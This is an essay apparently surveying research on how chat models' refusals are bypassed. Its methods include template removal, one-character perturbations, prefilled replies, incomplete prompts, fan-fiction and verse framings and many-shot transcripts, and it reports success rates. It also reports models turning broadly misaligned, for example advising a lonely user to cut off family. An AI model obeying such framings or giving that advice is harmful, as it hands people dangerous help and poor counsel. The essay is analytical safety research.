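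The model's persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Technical questions and practical how-to requests kept the model near the default assistant, while requests to write in a particular voice pulled it away. A story might therefore work on a chat model by changing its persona, whereas the ushers' handbook might get the model to write an ending while it is still close to the default assistant. Nobody seems to have tested this difference.

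Drift away from the assistant persona is moderately correlated with harmful replies. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

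The researchers also tested the link by changing the activations directly. They prompted the model to play a character likely to comply, which drew harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for harmful questions without such a role. Whenever the activations fell below a typical value on the axis, the researchers raised them to that value. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in the two models they tested, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. They conclude that tuning "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant persona.

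### How refusal depends on the chat template

The fixed format of the tuning conversations is the chat template. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the input for a single user message m as

b + r₁ + m + e + b + r₂

where b and e are special tokens that begin and end a turn, r₁ labels the user and r₂ labels the assistant. The model's reply follows r₂. Unlike the plain-text label "Assistant:", these tokens presumably appear almost nowhere in a model's training except in tuning conversations, so on the mixture account they should be very strong evidence that the assistant writes next.

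Jiang and colleagues measured how much refusal depends on this format by sending 520 harmful requests to chat models with the usual template, with all its markers removed, and with a different template. The different template was an OpenAI template for the four open models and Vicuna's template for GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier judged harmful.

| Chat model | Usual template | Markers removed | Different template |
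|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% |

Removing the markers made every model more harmful. Replacing them had little effect on the two Llama models and made Mistral less harmful, while Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were much more sensitive to which markers were used. The Llama models and Mistral evidently didn't need their exact template to keep refusing. A recognisable conversation may have been enough, which would fit the idea that the format acts as a frame.

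The rates without markers need some caution. When Jiang and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, Vicuna's rate was 90.6% instead of 40.4%, so about half of its replies were neither recognisable refusals nor harmful. *ASCII Attack* (2026) found that bypassing the template in a Gemma 4 model produced broken text, which harm classifiers marked as unsafe and phrase matching counted as compliance. The paper concluded that its data could not be used to estimate the template's effect on attacks.

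Much smaller changes can also undo refusal. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) added one meaningless character to the end of the template in eight open models and sent each model 100 harmful requests. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. This rule was right for 74 of the 80 replies they checked by hand.

| Chat model | Harmful replies, usual template | Harmful replies, one character added |
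|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The researchers count this as a successful attack on six of the eight models, though the rise was small for MPT and Falcon, and Falcon seldom refused to begin with. They trace the effect to the base model's training. In a sample of web text, this character, when it was a token by itself, was most often followed by a number. With the character added, the affected models often began their replies with a number, as if starting a list, which none had done without it. A pattern learned from ordinary documents had evidently survived tuning and could override the refusal. The two Llama models predicted nearly the same next tokens with or without the character, so this weakness is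 not inevitable.

A chat template does not always make a model safer. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), adding the template lowered the rate of harmful responses from 32.9% to 16.7% for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, but raised it from 24.3% to 42.4% for Qwen3 4B. Perhaps the template makes Qwen answer all requests more fully, including harmful ones. Qwen may also have learned many of its refusals before chat tuning, as other Qwen models seem to have done, which could make those refusals depend less on the template. Measuring how often and how well it answers harmless requests with and without the template would help separate these explanations.

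*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed the prompt template piece by piece to test whether a single component explains why models trained to imitate another model's outputs can become less safe. The format changed how much safety the models had lost, but no one component fully explained the loss, and the effect of removing the speaker labels varied from model to model.

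### How far into a reply the tuning reaches

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model's refusals began with one of two phrases 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model's began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

To see where tuning had changed the models, the researchers had the base and chat versions process the same harmful answers and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Some of this drop would occur without safety tuning, because a half-written sentence restricts the next word far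 more than an empty reply does.

A base model can look about as safe as a chat-tuned one if something else supplies the start of a refusal. When the base models chose their own first words, GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama's replies and 85.4% of Gemma's to be harmful. Starting the reply with a bare apology lowered both rates to about 14%, and a slightly longer opening that apologised and began to refuse lowered them to 2.1% and 1.0%. The chat versions had rates of 0% and 2.1% without a supplied opening.

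When the Llama chat model's replies were prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of them were harmful. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens.

Qi and colleagues explain how ordinary tuning could lead to this. For a request x and a harmful answer h whose first token is h₁,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, and little in the training reduces the second. People who write sample refusals don't start with half a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a partial harmful answer for later training to penalise. The shallow change is also easy to reverse. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates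 to the weights.

Tuning for other purposes can produce a similar pattern. Wang, Dravid and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. The models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens. In Olmo 3 7B, training raised the probability of one effective two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Giving the base model that opening raised its score on a maths test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the trained version's 75%. The researchers caution that multi-stage training may add abilities that an opening can't supply, and they found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B.

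### What the model represents after refusal fails

A chat model might comply after a prefill because it no longer registers the request as harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this in four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon prefilled each reply with a few words agreeing to the request. Refusals fell from at least 98% to 5% or less in three models, and from 63% to zero in the fourth.

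Kwon had also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For the harmful requests that the models now answered, the probe's average scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1. In the smallest model, these requests averaged 0.975, close to the 0.966 for the harmful requests it refused without a prefill. Harmless requests averaged 0.055.

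The prefill can't alter the probe's score, because the probe reads the last token of the request, which comes before the prefill. But the result does show that the models represented the harm strongly and complied anyway. Kwon then tried a weaker opening on 70 requests, and the model refused 41 of them. It was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores, which suggests that the representation still had some influence and that the stronger opening overrode it.

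Further experiments on the smallest model show where this happens. Kwon added the direction that represents harm back into the activations. Adding it over the prefill and roughly the next seven tokens restored refusals to 42%, about the same as adding it over the prefill and all 18 generated tokens. Adding it to only the later half restored 6%, even at double strength. The model's decision to refuse or comply could therefore still be changed for several tokens after the first, but not for much longer.

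To find out how the prefill works, Kwon blocked attention, the mechanism that lets the network use earlier tokens, between the early reply and the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%. In a control test, blocking a similar amount of attention to other parts of the prompt resulted in only 1% refusals. In the corresponding base model, blocking attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A larger base model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. Kwon infers that the prefill works mainly through ordinary text continuation, which tuning leaves in place. Tuning had also added a small tendency to refuse. When the block weakened the compliant continuation, the chat model shifted more probability to refusal words than the base model did.

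Kwon assumes that the base model has no refusals to restore, which is doubtful for a Qwen model because other Qwen base models often refuse. A base model that hardly ever refuses, such as OLMo 2 1B, would make a cleaner comparison. The study is also a single-author preprint, and its detailed experiments cover only small models. The same prefill left 24% of refusals in place in a 7-billion-parameter chat model and 15% in a 14-billion-parameter one.

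In one of Kwon's controls, the reply to a harmful request began by offering a poem. The model almost never refused, but none of its replies contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% when the reply began with the plain agreement. The offer of a poem took the place of a refusal, but it also made instructions an unlikely continuation. In the terms used earlier, w was high and q_D was low.

### Is a chat model still a base model underneath?

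These experiments support quite well the claim that a chat model can still continue text as its base model would. People sometimes make the stronger claim that tuning changes only the first few words, which is too strong.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signs of safety training well beyond the opening of a reply. It inserted the chat template's assistant label partway through a reply and read the activations there. Those activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones far more clearly than the activations at the last word of the reply did, and the distinction became clearer further into the reply. Inserting a line break instead worked much less well. The chat model therefore still represented harm late in a reply, in a form tied to the template. Some of this ability may come from the base model, since base models can also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

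The depth of the change also depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly tuning suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Standard training on preferred and rejected replies had some effect even deep into a reply, with an average suppression of 3.3 on the study's scale between positions 20 and 100. A staged version of the training raised that average to 9.0.

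Qi and colleagues made the Llama chat model more robust by fine-tuning it on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with a five-token harmful prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token prefill. The model's win rate in a general comparison of answer quality dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

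A document frame in the user's turn works only if the assistant doesn't refuse at the start of its reply. Suppose the cinema replaces its prompt-made assistant with a chat model, and a customer pastes in the half-finished handbook entry. If safety tuning is shallow, meaning it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and the reply opens with the film's running time, the model may continue the entry much as a base model would and reveal the ending. A model with deeper training might begin the entry and stop before the last scene. But Qi and colleagues trained on interrupted answers to direct requests, and it isn't known whether that training carries over to an interrupted handbook entry.

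## Is it the harmful text or the invitation to continue it that changes the model?

A half-finished document exposes a model to text and also invites it to write more of the same, and experiments rarely separate the exposure from the invitation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated them by giving chat models the same harmful answers in different settings. The answers had almost no effect on later replies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when it received them as excerpts to consult, but when it received them as examples to follow, about three in ten of its later replies were clearly bad, even on unrelated subjects.

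### Bad behaviour that spreads

The study measures a side effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, sometimes starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues credit Afonin and colleagues (2026) with showing that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger.

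As a harmless example, suppose a prompt contains eight sample chats in which an assistant gives away film endings. If someone then asks the model how to organise a surprise party and it suggests telling the guest of honour, the carelessness in the sample chats has carried over to a different subject.

Liu and colleagues point out that earlier prompts of this kind put harmful answers in repeated question-and-answer blocks and ended with an empty slot for the next answer. Either the harmful text or the empty slot could have caused the effect.

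### The same answers presented in two ways

Liu and colleagues built each prompt from eight harmful answers in a published dataset, which gave either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In the demonstration version, each answer followed the question it responded to, and the prompt ended with an empty answer slot. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. The model then answered one of 64 other questions. They repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, which gave 640 replies per version.

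Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as broadly misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50. Incoherent replies stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

| Subject of the eight answers | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Gap in points | Range of gaps across the ten sets |
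|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 | 11 to 41 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 | 20 to 44 |

The gap was positive in all 20 sets. It grew slightly, to 34.4 and 33.4 points, when the researchers ignored the coherence score.

Some of the 64 questions involved money or physical risk, where bad advice could simply be more of what the examples contained. On the 35 questions unrelated to either, the rates for finance were 28.6% after demonstrations and 1.1% after documents. For sports, they were 31.4% after demonstrations and 1.4% after documents. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off friends and family at home. After the documents, it suggested learning some of the language and getting to know people.

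Liu and colleagues also tried four layouts with 35 new questions chosen to bring out bad traits. The gaps were larger, between 51 and 68 points. The document version produced no misaligned replies in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject. The exception was sports advice laid out as a plain transcript, where 11.4% of replies were misaligned. Perhaps a transcript layout prompts the model to add another line even when the contents are only excerpts.

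The main result holds when people judge the replies instead of a model. Two people labelled 320 of the replies without knowing which version had produced them, and a third settled the few disagreements. They found misalignment in 31.3% of finance replies and 26.3% of sports replies after demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents.

### What works as an invitation

Unlike the other version, the documents have a heading, lack the original questions and leave no empty slot. To find out which difference matters, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 replies to each.

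| How the prompt presents the answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, then an empty answer slot | 37.5% |
| Excerpts to consult, under a heading | 0% |
| The same excerpts without the heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's earlier replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
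| Excerpts, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once a label presented the answers as mistakes or as someone else's, so the layout was not responsible. An explicit instruction to continue made even the excerpts dangerous. Another set of answers could change the exact order of the rates, but the difference between the rows that invite continuation and those that don't is very large.

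The mixture account would explain this, because excerpts in a reference file are weak evidence about how the assistant will write, while an empty slot below eight bad answers suggests that the same writer is about to answer again.

The instruction to continue the text could also have caused the misalignment on its own. To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote safe advice on the same subjects, with each piece within two words of the length of a harmful one, and presented both kinds with and without the instruction. On the 35 unrelated questions, 54.3% of replies were misaligned after harmful text with the instruction, for both finance and sports. When harmful text came without the instruction, the rates were 0% for finance and 1.4% for sports. Safe text produced no misaligned replies, with or without the instruction.

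Liu and colleagues conclude that harmful content is necessary but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. The claim that it is necessary needs a qualification, because a written description of a misaligned character, with no harmful answers, gave 68.8% with the financial version and 42.2% with the sports version. The prompt has to specify some bad way of behaving, and harmful examples are one way to do it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern, since a model told to carry on giving safe advice should do so. Looking for a mechanism inside an open model, gpt-oss-20B, they found a direction in its activations that tracked the combination of harmful text and instruction, but altering it did not reliably change the replies.

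The demonstrations are more interesting than the explicit instruction because they contain no request to imitate anything. A repeated pattern with a gap at the end was enough to get Gemini to continue it.

Format also matters when the harmful examples are training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of fine-tuning prompts without changing their content weakened emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

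### Whose words the model seems to be continuing

A chat model can also receive text in a tool message, which contains the output of an outside program the model has called, such as a search engine. Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in tool messages, using real multi-turn conversations instead of text that imitates one. They ran these conversations with and without the instruction to continue in the last message. They tested Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 35 new questions, and each figure below is based on 105 replies.

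| Model and subject | Assistant turns, no instruction | Assistant turns, instruction | Tool messages, no instruction | Tool messages, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

To measure how much the source of the text matters, the researchers calculated

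Γ = (assistant with instruction − assistant without) − (tool with instruction − tool without).

If the instruction works equally well on both kinds of message, Γ is zero. Γ was about 3 and 0 points for Gemini, but 34 and 17 for Grok. Gemini continued the harmful pattern regardless of its source, while Grok mostly did so only when the pattern looked like its own earlier behaviour. The evidence for Grok is suggestive but not conclusive. The intervals around its two values exclude zero, but the p-values were 0.094 and 0.063 after correction for multiple tests.

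Gemini's rates in this table are probably too low. One person checked 80 replies from the later experiments, confirmed all 14 that the judge had called misaligned, and found 20 more. Of the 11 Gemini replies that followed the instruction to continue, the person counted all 11 as misaligned, while the judge counted 2. None of the five Grok replies to tool messages with the instruction was misaligned.

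Liu and colleagues do not discuss a surprising difference between two of the conditions without the instruction. On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned replies 53% to 58% of the time when financial examples were written out as text with an empty slot, but only 4.8% of the time when similar answers appeared in real assistant turns. This is surprising because a real conversation also ends where the assistant should reply. Gemini may treat the written-out version as a document to complete and the real conversation as a new question to answer. If so, framing still strongly affects this chat model. However, the final messages in the two tests may have been worded differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

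### Models that did not change

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either version, but this screening test had only 32 replies per condition. A model that gives misaligned replies 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 32. The test could easily have missed an effect as weak as that of Kimi K2.5, which gave 6.2% misaligned replies after demonstrations of false beliefs and 0% after documents. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the judge, so it presumably scored its own replies. Grok, with 128 replies per condition, had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs.

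Liu and colleagues found no consistent gap in open models from the Qwen and Mistral families either, even with 128 examples. Most of these models refused or became incoherent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation, written as though Qwen3.5-9B had produced the answers. The model then gave no harmful answer to any of the 194 new medical questions it completed. But the harmful text still affected the model, which left another 46 questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. This never happened after correct examples.

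With two to eight financial demonstrations, about 40% of Gemini's coherent replies were misaligned. The rate fell to 9.4% with 32 demonstrations and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. A simple mixture account predicts a rise instead, because each bad answer should be further evidence that the next one will be bad. Tuning may have taught Gemini to recognise a long run of harmful examples as an attack. Liu and colleagues used only one series of examples here, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could also explain the fall.

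### Requests that stop before the end

An unfinished sentence is a much smaller invitation to continue. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* compares complete harmful requests with unfinished ones, so it measures direct compliance instead of a side effect. It also includes a base model.

The researchers started with 210 harmful questions in seven categories. To make the unfinished versions, they replaced the question mark with a comma and added the first word or words of another clause, leaving the model to complete it. They used nine types of ending, including ones that introduced a method, an example or a hypothetical case. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harm, and any score above 0 counted as a successful attack.

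When any score above 0 counted as a success, the attack success rate was 26.4% for complete requests and 38.4% for unfinished ones. With a stricter cutoff of above 0.5, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%. Human judges also found a gap in the Llama 3.1 8B chat model's replies to one type of ending, where 24.8% of complete requests and 47.1% of unfinished ones drew harmful text.

Leaving a sentence open is effective only when its ending leads towards the harmful answer. Endings that introduced a method or a numbered step were the most effective, while those that introduced a hypothetical case or a correction drew less harmful text than the complete questions. When the models refused, they usually finished the sentence first, so some harmful text could appear before the refusal.

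The chat template lowered the Llama chat model's rate for complete requests but raised Qwen3 4B's. It also changed the gap between complete and unfinished requests. Leaving a request unfinished raised Llama's rate by 25.0 points without the template but by only 1.5 points with it. Llama may treat an unfinished sentence as complete when the template's marker closes the user's turn. For Qwen, the template widened the gap from 8.3 points to 23.1.

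*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Kim, Park and Choi (2025), gives separate attack success rates for a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its chat version. The base model's rate on complete requests was 0% because it ended its output almost immediately and wrote nothing meaningful, not because it refused them.

| Model | Form of the request | Harmful text, no refusal | Harmful text, then a refusal |
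|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Complete | 0% | 0% |
| Base | Ending that introduces an example | 49% | 7% |
| Base | Ending that introduces a method | 70% | 3% |
| Chat | Complete | 6% | 3% |
| Chat | Ending that introduces an example | 39% | 5% |
| Chat | Ending that introduces a method | 41% | 26% |

With the method ending, the base model produced harmful text in 73% of cases and the chat model in 67%. The chat model went on to refuse in 26% of cases, compared with 3% for the base model. For this type of request, tuning affected what came after the harmful sentence much more than whether the model wrote it.

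The base model's jump from 0% to 73% overstates the effect of the invitation, because an empty reply is a poor baseline. A fairer baseline would be a complete request that the base model answers, such as one followed by a speaker label. The refusal rates already given for this model show that it can respond to direct requests in the right setting.

### Documents to consult and documents to complete

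A document frame can protect a model or endanger it, depending on whether the model is left to continue the document. Liu and colleagues' excerpts were complete and belonged to someone else, and the model only had to take them into account while answering a separate question. The ushers' handbook has a heading with nothing under it, so the natural next step is to write the missing section. A customer who pastes a complete handbook page and asks when the lights go up is giving the model evidence for an answer, while one who stops at the heading for the closing scene is giving it text to continue.

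The same distinction matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents and places the results in the prompt. Liu and colleagues built a collection that was half harmful and half safe, retrieved eight documents for each question and gave Gemini the same eight either as evidence or as behaviour to follow. On questions about the documents' subjects, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of sports answers were unsafe under the evidence framing, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% under the behaviour framing. Misalignment spread less clearly to the full set of 64 questions. In the finance test, 4.5% of coherent replies were misaligned under the behaviour framing and none under the evidence framing, but the difference was not significant after correction.

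A document supplied as evidence can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request, even if it contains no bad behaviour to imitate. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the retrieved documents were safe, compared with 0.3% when it had no documents. In some of these cases, the model repurposed harmless information from the documents. A long context might also weaken refusal whatever it contains, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) was designed to test that explanation separately from the effect of harmful documents.

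Liu and colleagues tested only chat models, and they mainly measured a side effect on answers to unrelated questions. Their results may not carry over to base models, or to document-frame attacks, which usually seek an answer to one direct request. A chat model that reads eight excerpts and then a question can answer as its default assistant. A base model has no such default, so even a finished set of excerpts may be an invitation to continue, because a list of eight could well have a ninth.

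## Which framings carry over to chat models?

Requests framed as fiction or verse have drawn harmful answers from a wide range of chat models, although a few models resist verse almost completely. Transcripts filled with examples of harmful answers worked on the leading models of 2023 but less well on some later ones. Fixed, familiar framings, such as presenting the request as an encyclopedia article, now nearly always fail on two recent Anthropic models.

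Most of the evidence comes from four studies. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested fan fiction in *Voices Across Registers*. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested verse in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested long transcripts in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Franco (2026) tested several disguises on Anthropic's models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The studies used different models, requests and judges, so the rates below give only a rough ranking of the genres.

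| Framing | Study | Chat models | Requests | Rate for comparison | Rate with the framing | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | Luo and colleagues, June 2026 | 8 | 290 | 27.8%, the average for six other framings | 73.1% | Four automated judges, at least two agreeing |
| Handwritten verse | Bisconti and colleagues, November 2025 | 25 | 20 | None | 62% | Three models, by majority |
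| Verse converted from prose by a model | Bisconti and colleagues, November 2025 | 25 | 1,200 | 8.1% in prose | 43.1% | Three models, by majority |
| Transcript of bad examples | Anil and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly Claude 2.0 | Several test sets | No success with 5 examples | Consistent success with 256 | A refusal classifier |
| Encyclopedia article, role-play and four other fixed disguises, pooled | Franco, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 7,826, each in six disguises | None | 0.17% and 0.04% | Five models, at least four agreeing |
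| Persuasive reasons | Franco, 2026 | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 7,826 | None | 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% | Five models, at least four agreeing |

### Fiction

Luo and colleagues used twelve subgenres from Archive of Our Own, a large public fan fiction site. Some have a distinctive form, such as screenplays and collections of letters, and others have a typical plot or setting, such as enemies who fall in love. They asked the models to write short scenes in these subgenres, with the harmful material as part of the story.

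The 27.8% in the table is the average success rate for six framings from earlier attacks, including verse, a story nested inside other stories, and a narrator with no restrictions. Because it is not the rate for plain requests, the comparison shows that fan fiction works better than most other framings, but not how much better it works than a plain request.

Fan-fiction messages were also longer than most of the others, which might have helped them succeed. To check this, the researchers had a model rewrite the six other framings at the same length. Their average success rate rose to about 35%, still less than half the rate for fan fiction. In a regression that accounted for length, the odds of success were about six times higher for fan fiction.

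But one of the six, a vivid narrative (also a kind of fiction), did almost as well as fan fiction once it was longer. It succeeded on 66% of the requests from one benchmark and 72% from the other, while fan fiction averaged 74% and 72%. The control is therefore good evidence that fan fiction beats verse or a nested story of the same length, but not that it beats every other kind of story. The rewriting may also have improved the messages in ways unrelated to length.

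In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues separated style from structure by combining each of the twelve styles with each of the six earlier framings and also testing each style alone. Fan-fiction style raised the success rate of every framing by a factor of 1.7 to 5.3. The styles alone averaged 76.9%. Only adding the vivid narrative improved on this, raising the rate to 83.4%, while adding verse lowered it to 60.1% and nesting the story lowered it to 57.2%. These figures support the researchers' conclusion that style matters more than structure.

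"Style" here seems to mean mostly vocabulary and spelling. A classifier using only short sequences of characters identified the subgenre of 98.6% of messages on unseen requests. A classifier using 15 general measures, such as sentence length and question mark frequency, identified 38.6%, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

The form of the text may matter too. In a separate set of single messages, screenplays had the highest success rate, 89.4%, followed by letters and diaries at 83.6%. The five subgenres with a distinctive form or narrative voice averaged 84%, compared with 74% for the seven with a typical plot or setting. Luo and colleagues did not group the subgenres this way, so the pattern needs a separate test.

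Six of the eight models were small open ones, which account for much of the effect. The success rate on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 was 15.3% with the six earlier framings and 90.7% with fan fiction. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 26.1% and 56.1%. The earlier framings already worked about half the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so fan fiction made no clear difference there (53.3% and 56.7%). The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which were the most resistant to verse.

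### Verse

The two headline figures for verse, 62% and 43%, come from different sets of requests. The 62% is for 20 handwritten poems, in English and Italian, about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The 43% is for 1,200 requests converted to verse from an established benchmark with 12 categories of harm. Only the converted requests have a prose version for comparison, so their rise from 8.1% to 43.1% is the better measure of what verse adds. The gap between the two headline figures could come from the quality of the poems or the choice of requests.

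The average also conceals very large differences between developers.

| Developer | Harmful replies to prose | Harmful replies to converted verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

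One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer harmful replies to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%), so the word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong.

Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models were more resistant. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 6.1% of the conversions, the mini version to 3.7% and the nano version to 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may fail to work out what a poem is asking for. If so, it should also do badly on harmless requests in verse, such as a rhymed question about how a film ends.

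The judges add some uncertainty because all three were also among the 25 models tested, and one had written the conversions. Five people checked 600 replies and mostly agreed with the judges. However, a reply could count as unsafe for engaging willingly with the request, even if it gave no instructions, so the rates don't show how often verse led to usable answers.

Luo and colleagues included verse among their six earlier framings. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded with 20% of the requests from one benchmark and 15% from the other. Bisconti and colleagues got 66.7% from the same model with converted verse and 100% with handwritten poems. The two studies used different poems, requests and judges, any of which could explain the gap, so a success rate for verse is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

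### Transcripts full of examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long invented transcript in which an assistant complies with one bad request after another, followed by the real request. A version for the cinema's assistant would contain hundreds of sample chats in which it gives away endings. The sample chats are harmful demonstrations, so the attack supplies examples of bad behaviour as well as a document to continue.

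Anil and colleagues found that success depends on the number of examples, n, through a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply, in nats. C sets how unlikely the reply is at first, α sets how quickly more examples make it likely, and K is a floor that adding examples cannot lower.

Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0 (all invented values), and the harmful reply is a single word. With one example, the shortfall is 8 nats, which gives the reply a probability of about 0.03%. With 16 examples, the shortfall falls to 2 nats and the probability rises to 14%. With 256 examples, the shortfall is 0.5 nats and the probability is 61%.

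If safety training doubles C, the attacker needs 1,024 examples to get back to 61%, four times as many as before but still feasible with a long context. If it halves α instead, the attacker needs 65,536. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary chat tuning made harmful replies less likely at the start but did not reduce α.

The attack worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On questions that test for malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models. On requests for malicious help, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples than smaller ones.

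Two further tests are more informative about framing. In one, Anil and colleagues changed only the speaker labels, by swapping them, translating them or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". This left α about the same but seemed to make the attack more effective. Since the content was the same, the change came from the document's format. They suggest that the new labels made the prompts less like the conversations used in safety training.

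In the other test, the examples covered different subjects from the final request. Examples from a single subject failed, but examples from many subjects worked about as well as examples on the same subject as the request. A varied transcript is stronger evidence of an assistant who will answer anything, because a narrow one may only suggest carelessness about one subject.

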